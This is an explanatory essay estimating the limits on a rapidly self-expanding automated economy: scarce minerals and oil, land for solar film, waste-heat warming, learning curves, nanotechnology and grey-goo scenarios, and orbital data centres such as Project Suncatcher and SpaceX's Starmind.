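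Over the first several doublings, Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This lowers the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week. The effect is small because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for investment goods, and because a fast-growing economy relies mostly on steel, whose ore is abundant. Binder's larger allowance for more expensive mining and energy comes mostly from fossil fuels.

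Oil is a tighter limit for an economy that keeps present methods. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, whereas most oil is burned. By the end of 2024, producers had extracted 1,572 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building today's structures and equipment took about 500 billion barrels. Expanding the economy fourfold would mean building three times as much again, which would use all the remaining recoverable oil.

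Even a fourfold expansion is too optimistic, because it leaves no oil for transport, heating or chemicals during the build-out. If we include Binder's allowance for those uses, each additional stock takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and oil runs out when the economy is 2.5 to 3.1 times its present size. A commenter pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas. Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said his limit applies only to today's production methods. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, leaving aside its effect on the climate.

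By the same commenter's quick calculation, extracting today's yearly amounts of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The commenter added that people would use less as prices rose, but that gold is fairly important in electronics. The calculation is weak evidence of a limit on growth, because most newly mined gold goes into jewellery, coins and bars, and that gold could be used for electronics instead. Binder's film contains neither gold nor silver. One electrode is a layer of zinc oxide with some aluminium, and the other is carbon.

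Some substitutes work less well. The rare-earth metal dysprosium keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so robots built with them would need heavier motors. Dysprosium makes up a very small part of rare-earth ores, so Binder expects an automated economy to mine 50 to 100 times as much material as it uses and store or discard the rest. Iridium is easier to avoid, because alkaline electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, don't need it. Another type of electrolyser needs 400 kilograms per gigawatt, so the seven or eight tonnes mined each year are enough for less than 20 gigawatts.

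### How much power the land can provide

Binder's film delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so covering all of it with film would give about 6 petawatts (PW) at that average, or 330 times today's energy use. The table shows how soon an economy starting from 18 terawatts would reach this and other levels of energy use.

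| Area covered with film | Power | Doublings from 18 TW | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An area the size of the Sahara | 0.36 PW | 4.3 | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| A tenth of all land | 0.6 PW | 5.0 | 5 years | 12 weeks |
| All land | 6 PW | 8.4 | 8 years | 4½ months |
| All land and sea | 20 PW | 10.2 | 10 years | 5½ months |

Solar plants now generate 320 gigawatts on average. Starting from only that power, the film would need 14 doublings to cover all the land, which would take seven and a half months at 16 days per doubling.

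The 6 PW figure is too high because much of the land is far less sunny than a desert, and builders would have to cover every farm, forest and city. The figure also leaves out losses in batteries and power lines. In Binder's main design, these losses raise the film needed per delivered watt by half, so all the land would supply only about 4 PW, too little for the 6 PW system in his table of elements. But growth would reach this lower limit only a little over half a doubling sooner.

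### New heat and reused sunlight

Sunlight that reaches the ground mostly turns into heat, and so does the electricity a solar panel makes from it. Ground-based solar power therefore warms the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would otherwise reflect.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, study how long a planet could stay habitable as its inhabitants used more and more energy. They calculate that this extra heat is at most about 30% of the power produced. But their calculation treats all the light a panel absorbs as usable power, and they acknowledge that the result is a minimum.

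For Binder's film, the extra heat could be larger. Suppose bright desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and the film reflects 10%. At a site that receives 200 watts per square metre, the film would absorb 50 watts more than the sand did while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Over dark forest, which already reflects little light, the film would add almost no heat.

Nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. A reactor that converts a third of its heat into electricity releases 120 watts of heat to deliver 40 watts of electricity. Power beamed down from solar collectors in orbit also adds heat, but the collectors release their waste heat in space, so delivering 40 watts would add only slightly more than 40 watts of heat, about as much as the film adds in a bright desert.

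### How far new heat would warm the Earth

In a stable climate, the Earth radiates as much energy as it receives. Extra heat raises the temperature until the two match again, and by the Stefan–Boltzmann law the final warming is

warming = T₀ × [(1 + Q ÷ F)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 K. Q is the new heat, and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. This is the formula Balbi and Lingam use, written in total watts. If Q is 1% of F, the fourth root of 1.01 is 1.0025, and the surface warms by about 0.7 °C. The same calculation gives 0.6 °C if it starts from 255 K, the average temperature at which the Earth radiates to space.

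The next table applies the formula to larger amounts of new heat.

| New heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Times present energy use | Doublings from 18 TW | Final warming, before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 PW | 1% | 67 | 6.1 | 0.7 °C |
| 10 PW | 9% | 570 | 9.2 | 6 °C |
| 18 PW | 15% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 °C |
| 21 PW | 18% | 1,200 | 10.2 | 12 °C |
| 87 PW | 72% | 4,800 | 12.2 | 42 °C |

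Balbi and Lingam take 6 °C of warming as a danger level because a modelling study found that rapid warming of that size might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Warming of 42 °C could start a *moist greenhouse*, in which so much water vapour rises high into the atmosphere that the planet gradually loses its oceans.

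Today, waste heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would average 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as those gases trap. An economy that grows by 2% a year would take over 200 years to reach that level, but one that doubles every year would take six.

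The amount of warming therefore depends heavily on the source of the power. If reactors produced 6 PW of electricity at an efficiency of one-third, they would release 18 PW of heat and eventually warm the Earth by about 10 °C. If film covering all the land supplied the same power and absorbed, on average, 15 percentage points more of the sunlight than the ground beneath it, it would add about 4.5 PW of heat and warm the planet by 2.6 °C.

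The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Climate scientists estimate that feedbacks roughly double or triple the direct warming from carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations for the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat in 2100, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. But even if feedbacks tripled the warming, the economy would reach each temperature only about one and a half doublings sooner.

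Balbi and Lingam also give a much lower ceiling, which appears to be a mistake. They conclude that a planet leaves its star's habitable zone once its inhabitants use roughly 0.3 to 1 PW, yet their formula gives only 0.6 °C of warming for 1 PW. They seem to have entered the limits of the zone as multiples of the sunlight the Earth receives, although the equation requires watts per square metre. In the correct units, the ceiling would be more than a thousand times higher. This corrected ceiling would be far too high for the Earth, because it applies to a planet that starts at the cold outer edge of the zone.

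### The delay before the sea warms

The table gives final temperatures, but the sea takes time to warm. Heating its top 70 metres by one degree takes about 10²³ joules. An economy that doubles every 16 days would have released only about 2 × 10²² joules by the time it reached 10 PW, enough to warm that layer by 0.2 °C. An economy that doubles once a year would have released more than twenty times as much heat by the time it reached 10 PW, and the layer would be between 2 and 3 °C warmer, even after radiating some of that heat away.

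A very fast economy could therefore pass 10 PW months before most of the climate damage appeared, and could avoid some of that damage by shutting down or moving its plants soon afterwards. The Earth's capacity to shed heat limits power use over years much more than power use over a few weeks.

Builders could also block some sunlight, as Balbi and Lingam mention. Each 1% blocked would allow 1.2 PW of new heat without changing the average temperature. Blocking 1% from space would take a shade of at least 1.3 million square kilometres. Plants and solar panels on the ground would receive less light.

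### Keeping the Earth habitable

To keep the Earth habitable, people would have to stop expanding their energy use well before they reached the physical limits. Suppose they cover a tenth of the land with film and allow reactors to release 1.2 PW of heat. The film would supply 0.6 PW and the reactors 0.4 PW. The total of 1 PW is just under six doublings above today's energy use. Where to stop depends on how much land people choose to cover and how much warming they accept. With climate feedbacks, the reactors alone could warm the Earth by 1.5 to 2 °C, so a cautious society might stop earlier.

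A builder with no interest in keeping the Earth habitable could use the remaining land and the sea, and let the surface get hot. After about 13 doublings, new heat would equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and the formula gives an average surface temperature of 69 °C, at which many machines can work. After 17 doublings, it gives about 340 °C, hot enough to melt the solder in ordinary electronics. The real temperature would be higher because water vapour from the oceans would trap more heat, so heat would stop the growth of surface industry well before the seventeenth doubling.

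Scarce elements such as caesium constrain both builders, who cannot make more but can look for designs that need less. The main difference between the builders is about seven doublings of growth on Earth, from 1 PW to the point where new heat matches absorbed sunlight. Stopping at 1 PW means giving up about seven years of growth at one doubling a year, or less than four months at one every 16 days, unless the builder can move its power plants and their waste heat off the planet.

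## Whether smaller machines could grow faster

The estimates so far mostly concern machines about the size of today's. Some bacteria copy themselves in 20 minutes, and small organisms generally multiply faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect that once builders cannot make large machines reproduce any faster, they will turn to smaller ones, and eventually to *nanotechnology*, machines with working parts the size of molecules.

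### Why small machines are quick

A small machine has less distance to cover. An arm moving at one metre per second takes a second to travel a metre, but a millionth of a second to travel a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). The strength of the arm's material limits how fast it can move, and this limit is about the same at every size. A 100-kilogram robot arm that places a one-kilogram block every second handles its own weight in 100 seconds. If every length were a million times smaller, the block would still weigh a hundredth as much as the arm, but the arm would place a million blocks a second and handle its own weight in a ten-thousandth of a second. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler making this argument in a public debate in 2003.

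A small machine also has more surface for each kilogram, and it takes in material and light, and sheds heat, through its surface. Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what this means for a ball-shaped machine that runs on sunlight. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gives a formula that amounts to

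copying time = (4 × ρ × E × R) ÷ (3 × e × I)

where R is the radius of the ball, ρ its density, E the energy needed to build a kilogram of it, e the fraction of the light it turns into useful power, and I the strength of the sunlight. Freitas assumes a density twice that of water, 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, an overall efficiency of 5%, and 100 to 400 watts of light per square metre. A ball with a radius of one micrometre then copies itself in roughly 4 to 15 hours. A ball a tenth as wide needs a tenth of the time, while a solid ball one metre in radius would need at least 400 years.

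For a machine powered by sunlight, being thin matters more than being small, so nobody would build a large one as a solid ball. Binder's solar film can cover a desert and still generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day, because it weighs only 100 grams per square metre. Freitas's smallest balls are lighter still, and the one-micrometre version weighs less than 3 grams for each square metre it shades.

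### Bacteria, flies and rats

Living things show how fast self-copying machines can grow, at least under good conditions.

| Organism | Doubling time | What it shows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | A complete machine can copy itself in minutes | Rich food and the right temperature |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | About 2 hours | Sunlight can power growth this fast | Water with dissolved minerals |
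| Flies | 1–6 days | Animals with brains can double in days | Food that other organisms made |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | So can larger, stronger animals, in weeks | Food that other organisms made |

The one-day figure for flies is a rough calculation by Davidson and Hadshar. A fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult at 29 °C, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days if every egg survived. Measurements on house flies, a related insect, show slower growth. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* reports doubling times of 3.7 to 5.9 days for house flies from five dairies in Saudi Arabia. The rat figure comes from a school biology textbook.

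Davidson and Hadshar use animals as their model because bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy. They conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But flies and rats are a poor model of an economy that has to make everything for itself, because they eat food that plants have slowly made by collecting energy. Algae are a better model in this respect, since they build themselves from light, air, water and minerals. However, as Binder points out, algae cannot supply electricity or hold up a large structure. No organism sends energy across hundreds of kilometres, either.

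Small machines would also need direction on what to build. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators might have instincts that make them stop copying themselves at some point and build more complex machines instead, or that they might take orders from an AI. They concede that flies may be unable to take orders, because nobody can program a fly's brain as they can a computer chip.

### How experience could speed up growth

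Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to take about a year to double at first, far longer than populations of flies or rats can take. They expect experience to close the gap. In their model, costs halve with every one to five doublings of the robot stock, so the same economy can then build robots, and the equipment that makes them, twice as fast.

The next table starts from a doubling time of one year. It adds a slower case, in which costs halve only after ten doublings.

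| Doublings needed to halve costs | Doubling time reaches 6 months after | 3 months after | 6½ weeks after | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1½ years | 1¾ years | 8-fold |
| 3 | 3 years | 4½ years | 5¼ years | 512-fold |
| 5 | 5 years | 7½ years | 8¾ years | 33,000-fold |
| 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 17½ years | a billionfold |

Each step takes half as long as the one before, so the model, taken literally, fits infinitely many doublings into twice the length of the first step, or six years if costs halve after every three doublings. Something has to stop the growth sooner. On Earth, it would probably be a lack of room to grow, since energy use can double only 13 times before it matches the sunlight the planet absorbs.

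Davidson and Hadshar think there is more room for growth than this, because they count robots rather than energy. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ of them if each used as little power as a human body. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. By the end of those doublings, the doubling time is a few days in their slow case, a few hours in their middle case and less than a second in their fast case. Freitas thinks even one second is probably unachievable for a machine of only 70 million atoms.

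They acknowledge a weakness in this calculation, which is that robots also need factories, mines and power stations, and these may improve more slowly. These industries are already large, so they have fewer doublings left in which to reduce costs. Suppose we count doublings from today's energy use. If costs halve after every three doublings, the economy's doubling time falls from a year to about 18 days by the time it uses as much energy as the Earth absorbs. If halving costs takes ten doublings, it falls only to about five months. An economy that stopped at one petawatt to keep the Earth habitable would have just six doublings, and its doubling time would fall to three months in the first case and eight in the second.

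Learning rates in other industries do not settle which case is more likely. Costs halved after production doubled 1 to 2.5 times in computer hardware, 2 to 5 times in mostly electrical industries, and up to 10 times in chemicals, energy and farming. Growing economies need a lot of chemicals and energy, so a limit of five doublings seems optimistic. The only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish the data behind it. The figure for the whole economy is three doublings, but of research spending rather than production, so it applies only if research grows as fast as the stock of robots.

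Goods can also become cheaper without growth speeding up. The Von Neumann rate of American industry has fallen since 1947 despite 70 years of experience, because manufacturers mainly learned to save labour. An automated economy would try to save equipment instead, but no industry has a long record of doing that. Experience also cannot reduce the energy needed to make iron or aluminium much below half its present level.

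Delays would also reduce the speedup. Suppose better equipment would allow an economy to double 16 times as fast, every three weeks instead of every year, but new factories still take three months to enter service. The economy would then double only every nine weeks, according to the formula for production lags. For it to double as fast as flies do, builders would have to shorten construction times about as much as they cut the cost of the machines.

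### Factories that place single molecules

Drexler's proposal would go much further than gradual learning. *Atomically precise manufacturing* means building objects by guiding reactive molecules to chosen places, where they bond. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) argues that tiny devices can hold and position molecules accurately enough for this, and that computer models of stiff structures show factory-like systems could do it quickly. An outline on Nanowerk (2013) compares such a factory to digital electronics because both use large arrays of tiny, fast devices, though the factory's devices would handle molecules instead of bits.

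Small machines can build large products if they work in stages. In an example from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a one-metre unit assembles a product from eight parts. In the same time, four half-metre units can make eight such parts, and sixteen quarter-metre units can make the 64 smaller parts that go into them, so each stage keeps up with the next. Drexler's proposed desktop factory would have ten stages and weigh about a kilogram. It could copy itself in about an hour, provided it could make all its own components.

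This design also avoids a weakness of simple replicators. Foresight Institute's *Limited expensive nanofactories* argues that two small factories should build one larger factory with specialised production lines, rather than two more copies of themselves. If so, the fastest-growing system might be quite large, though made of many small moving parts.

The one-hour copying time doesn't account for what the factory needs from outside. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that tried to develop such machines, lists electric power, cooling and simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas. If building it takes 100 MJ per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would use 28 kilowatts. Supplying this would take about 700 square metres of Binder's film, which weighs 70 kilograms and takes 28 times as much energy to make as the factory. The factory and its film together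 would need nearly a day to double, even if nothing else slowed them down.

More efficient chemistry would help. The 100 MJ is Drexler's estimate for methods not specifically designed to save energy, and he thinks the loss could in theory fall to 0.1 MJ per kilogram. According to Freitas, no known design comes close. A machine that took its carbon from the air would still need at least 33 MJ for each kilogram of diamond, because turning carbon dioxide into diamond and oxygen takes that much energy.

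Binder reaches a similar conclusion about whole economies. Much of the 10-day payback time of his solar system comes from batteries and power lines, and nanotechnology would not remove the need for them. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a battery can hold, however precisely it is built, and a wire still needs enough metal to carry the current. He therefore expects that an economy that stores power overnight and sends it long distances would take weeks to double. If all the work happened where the light fell, panel thickness would limit growth, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Algae grow faster because they are thinner and need no protective plastic, but a layer that thin would have little strength or equipment for other work.

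### Replicators that eat the biosphere

Freitas studied the most extreme use of such machines, in which they multiply by consuming all living matter, a scenario often called grey goo. Living matter would supply them with both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock contains hardly any usable energy. He takes 100 seconds as the shortest plausible copying time. At that speed, a single machine's descendants could turn the biosphere's carbon into more than a trillion tonnes of machines in about two hours.

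Transport would not slow growth much if someone scattered the first machines widely. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but 40 minutes from a million. Scarce elements could matter more, since a shortage of sulphur might make copying take up to 41 times as long.

Heat is the tightest limit. Once waste heat has warmed the surface to the highest temperature the machines can tolerate, they can convert only a fixed amount of material per day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Freitas calculates that, with a limit of 300 K, the machines reach this point when they weigh 0.001% as much as all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings then take about seven months, rather than the half hour they would take without the heat limit. He estimates that consuming the biosphere would take about 20 months if the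 machines warmed the Earth by only 4 °C.

These times look too long. The 20 months correspond to about 5 × 10²³ joules of waste heat, but Freitas himself estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Machines powered by biomass cannot give off more heat than it contains, so about four months would fit the same warming better. McCluskey also objected that the machines need not digest everything they destroy. They could convert a tenth of the biomass and cut up or store the rest, which might let the destruction spread ten times faster.

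Even with both corrections, machines that first double in minutes would take about two days for their last doubling if they kept the surface at 300 K. Sunlight similarly limits machines that float in the air and build themselves from its gases. Freitas calculates that such machines, each about half a micrometre across, could copy themselves in 46 minutes and cover the whole sky in two days. After that they would shade one another, so growth would slow from exponential to a constant rate, and using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days. A very short copying time therefore speeds up growth from a single machine far more than it speeds up the last doublings.

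### Whether such machines are possible

The chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler's opponent in the 2003 debate, doubted that anyone could build them. He argued that controlling a reaction takes many atoms that move together around the molecules, in other words something much like an enzyme, the kind of protein that cells use for this purpose. A blogger who writes about chemistry extends the argument. bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, considers one by one the ways in which a microscopic replicator might improve on life:

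- *Working without water.* Surfaces stick together strongly at this scale, so parts without liquid between them would clump. A vacuum would be worse, because gas would leak in whenever the machine moved material in or out.
- *Rigid arms.* Enzymes have to change shape to work, and at room temperature they shake violently. An arm that holds one cannot place a molecule exactly.
- *Diamond parts.* Adding carbon to diamond takes chemicals reactive enough to destroy any enzyme, and a machine inside a diamond shell could not easily open the shell to divide.

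A machine that used enzymes to solve these problems would also need the equipment to make the enzymes, and bhauth thinks it would then be a living cell with arms that served no purpose.

One commenter replied that the argument treats each change separately, although several changes together might avoid problems that each causes alone. For example, a machine that ran on electricity would not have to carry fuel molecules into its vacuum. The commenter accepted that dry machines might copy themselves more slowly than bacteria, but said they could still be worth building if they made things cells cannot, such as better computers. This reply is reasonable, and it applies better to Drexler's proposal than to grey goo, because a sealed desktop factory can take in purified chemicals and has far less outer surface per kilogram to leak through than a free-living microbe. But the commenter did not explain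 how the arms would stay free of stray molecules or release what they carry.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes how the Nanofactory Collaboration ran into that last problem when simulating a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the carbon to hold it, and tends to take the carbon with it when it pulls away. With a germanium tip, placement failed in four out of five simulations. A later paper claimed success every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

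The only experimental team in the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months with little more than a few blurred images of the surface. It switched to silicon, where it flipped a mechanical switch made of atoms. The collaboration had planned to finish its first three stages by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030, but it faded out in the early 2010s without having placed a carbon atom on diamond. Because one small team tried one difficult material, the failure is weak evidence that such machines are impossible, but it is better evidence that a simulation of a tool is a poor guide to whether anyone can use it.

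### How long the research would take

titotal guesses that, at the 2023 pace of research, molecular factories are at least 60 years away, if they ever work. Advocates have been far too optimistic before. In 1995 Drexler suggested they would arrive around 2015, and in 1999 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected them by 2010. But these forecasts leave open how fast AI systems much more capable than people could do the research, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a reply.

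Kokotajlo and titotal agree more about what is possible than about timing. Kokotajlo gives an 80% chance that physics allows a general-purpose diamond factory that can copy itself, while titotal gives at most 10%. If the machine can be made of any material, both give about a 95% chance that something could outdo bacteria, though titotal does not know by how much. Whether a diamond factory is possible is therefore a poor test of whether any small machine could outdo bacteria.

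Kokotajlo and titotal disagree about whether a million superintelligent AIs could develop such a machine within a few years. Kokotajlo guesses the chance is about 50%, but admits he has no real basis for the number. titotal thinks they could not, because experiments would delay them. Accurate simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and people still have to order parts, prepare samples and diagnose failures. An automated laboratory would remove some of these delays, but somebody would have to build it first. Kokotajlo replies that people could do the work under AI direction, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two to build.

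Neither establishes how many experiments the research would need, or how many would have to wait for earlier results. An economy with abundant robots could build thousands of laboratories and test many materials at once, so nanotechnology might well come after the first industrial doublings. But more laboratories would not speed up steps that must be done in sequence. If the research involved a hundred such steps, and each would normally take ten months, as long as Moriarty's team spent on diamond, laboratories that worked ten times as fast would still need about eight years.

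## The first steps off the Earth: launch, orbit and the Moon

An economy that has used up the Earth's room for waste heat can keep growing if it moves its power plants into space. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing it, compared with an average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground. A satellite in a *dawn–dusk orbit*, which follows the line between day and night, almost never enters the Earth's shadow and so needs few batteries. The research group Forethought estimates in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that a panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025) gives a figure of up to eight times when the ground site is at middle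 latitudes.

The most convenient orbits have limited room. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn–dusk orbits close to the Earth to have room for terawatts of computing. For comparison, humanity already uses 18 terawatts. A much larger swarm of satellites would have to orbit the Sun.

### The energy needed to leave

Lifting a kilogram completely out of a planet's gravity takes at least

energy = G × M ÷ R

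where M is the planet's mass, R its radius and G the gravitational constant. The table compares this minimum with the output of various collectors in sunlight as strong as the Earth receives. The two solar arrays are Forethought's estimates for a present-day design and a stripped-down one. The film is as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, and turns 25% of the light into electricity.

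| Launched from | Least energy (MJ/kg) | Repaid by present array (91 W/kg) | By stripped-down array (189 W/kg) | By thin film (3,400 W/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 | 8 days | 4 days | 5 hours |
| Mercury | 9 | 27 hours | 13 hours | 44 minutes |
| Moon | 3 | 9 hours | 4 hours | 15 minutes |

A collector that stayed near Mercury would recover its launch energy six to seven times sooner than this, because the sunlight there is that much stronger. A satellite in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, needs only about 34 MJ per kilogram, because it doesn't have to escape the Earth's gravity.

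Rockets use far more energy than the minimum needed to reach orbit. Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant to lift some 150 tonnes of cargo. Roughly a thousand tonnes of the propellant is methane, which holds about 330 MJ of energy per kilogram of cargo, ten times the minimum for a low orbit. The present array would generate that much energy per kilogram of its own mass in six weeks. Based on Beck's figures for ordinary panels, making the array would take about as much energy as launching it. If nothing else limited growth, solar power in orbit could therefore double in about two months with today's panels and chemical rockets.

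Power that stays in orbit offsets the energy used for launch only in accounting terms, because the rocket's fuel comes from the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that beaming power down has long been the hard part of such schemes. They propose putting the computers in orbit and sending down only the results.

The money spent on launching a solar array takes much longer to recover than the energy. Forethought estimates that each kilowatt of continuous power requires about 18 kilograms of present-day array, allowing for wear over five years. At today's launch price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, getting the array into orbit adds about 60 cents to the cost of every kilowatt-hour it delivers. At $100 per kilogram, it would add 4 cents. Fuel accounts for little of today's price. SpaceX reuses the boosters of its present Falcon rockets, typically about 15 times, but has to build a new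 upper stage for every flight. For a fully reusable Starship, propellant and ground operations would cost only about $13 per kilogram.

### Computing in orbit in late 2026

On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in space. Google built the satellite with the company Planet, and it shared a SpaceX rocket with other payloads (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar panels, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google had already tested chips of the same type in a proton beam, and they survived a radiation dose equal to what they would receive in five years in orbit.

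WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips run for only 15 minutes at a time because the satellite cannot shed their heat fast enough to run them for longer. Beals, who leads the project, called the satellite "a very minimal test" and doubted that computing in space would be cheaper than on Earth within five years. Google plans to fly two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links. The eventual design is a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometre of its centre. The startup Starcloud had already launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and run an AI model on it.

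SpaceX has much larger plans, for a constellation of up to a million computing satellites called Starmind. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit now. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio in the United States, approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, the approval covers only particular radio links for backup and emergencies, and SpaceX must submit more documents before flying satellites outside the debris rules that the FCC has already accepted. SpaceX has to operate one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by November 2040.

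Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's request. Their objections were partly about collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX told investors it expects to deploy the first computing satellites as early as 2028. Blue Origin is still waiting for a decision on its own request, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

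In its application, SpaceX described the project as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the whole output of its star. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so a million would generate up to 250 gigawatts. That is about 1.4% of the power humanity uses, and it would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's output.

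### Whether it could pay

Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of computing over five years would cost $37.6 billion in a data centre on the Earth's power grid. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or $35.0 billion at $100. The computers account for $25.6 billion of each total, so free sunlight cannot save very much. Forethought expects few data centres in orbit before 2030 but thinks that much of the new capacity could go there during the 2030s, if Starship becomes routinely reusable and AI does not transform the economy first.

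The saving of 7% at $100 per kilogram is smaller than the uncertainty about repairs. Broken chips in orbit would not be replaced, as they are on Earth. In one of Meta's clusters, chips failed at a rate of about 9% a year, which would leave 62% of them working after five years. Forethought therefore raises the cost of everything except the chips by 38%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *will we really put data centers in space*, thinks it is generous to assume that chips fail no faster in space than on the ground. The commenter adds that a data centre on Earth can keep using old chips for as long as they are worth running, whereas a satellite may reach the end of its life while its chips are still useful.

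Computing work done in orbit also has to suit satellites with limited links between them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares a gigawatt data centre of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites of similar power. Cables can connect the racks so that any half of them can send data to the other half at full speed. If the satellites form a flat grid and each links only to its neighbours, the number of links across the middle grows with the square root of the number of satellites, so 8,000 satellites have about 89. Van Berkel concludes that orbiting computers might answer users' requests economically but are unlikely to compete at training the largest models.

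### The weight of the radiators

A gigawatt of computing in orbit has to radiate away a gigawatt of heat. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, a gigawatt would need 77,000 tonnes of them, several times the weight of the solar arrays. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could reach 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, pipes and coolant included, which would cut the weight to between 2,800 and 5,700 tonnes. The panels would be thinner than the station's and run much warmer, at 20 to 40 °C. Nobody has flown radiators this light at anywhere near the necessary scale.

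The radiator area a satellite needs depends heavily on the assumed temperature. Van Berkel calculates that a satellite producing 40 kilowatts of heat needs only 19 square metres of double-sided radiator, but he assumes the radiator runs at 97 °C and ignores the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Modern chips slow themselves down at around 85 °C, so the coolant has to be cooler than that. With Forethought's figures for a 40 °C radiator, the same satellite would need 46 square metres.

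SpaceX's published design has the same problem. A Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. At 60 °C, the highest coolant temperature Forethought considers practical, an ideal black surface of that size sheds about 150 kilowatts. If the satellite's full peak power of 250 kilowatts went into the chips, the radiators would have to reach 103 °C. The chips will probably use much less than the peak power; otherwise, SpaceX will need chips that tolerate more heat. Either way, radiator area limits how much computing the satellite can do, however much sunlight its arrays collect.

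### Rockets and factories

Estimates of the mass to launch per kilowatt of computing differ by a factor of four. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, expects satellites to weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which van Berkel estimates would take about 50 Starship flights. Forethought's slower scenario has 1,095 flights for about 4 gigawatts, which implies roughly 40 kilograms per kilowatt if each flight carries 150 tonnes. The Federal Aviation Administration currently allows 145 Starship launches a year across all sites, enough to launch about half a gigawatt a year on Forethought's figures and about three gigawatts on Musk's.

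Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost test* (2026), so permits are not yet the limit. When Forethought published its analysis in May 2026, SpaceX had caught and reused a booster but had never recovered an upper stage for another flight. It has since caught an upper stage with its launch tower's arms, the Los Angeles Times reports, but the booster from the same attempt exploded a day earlier.

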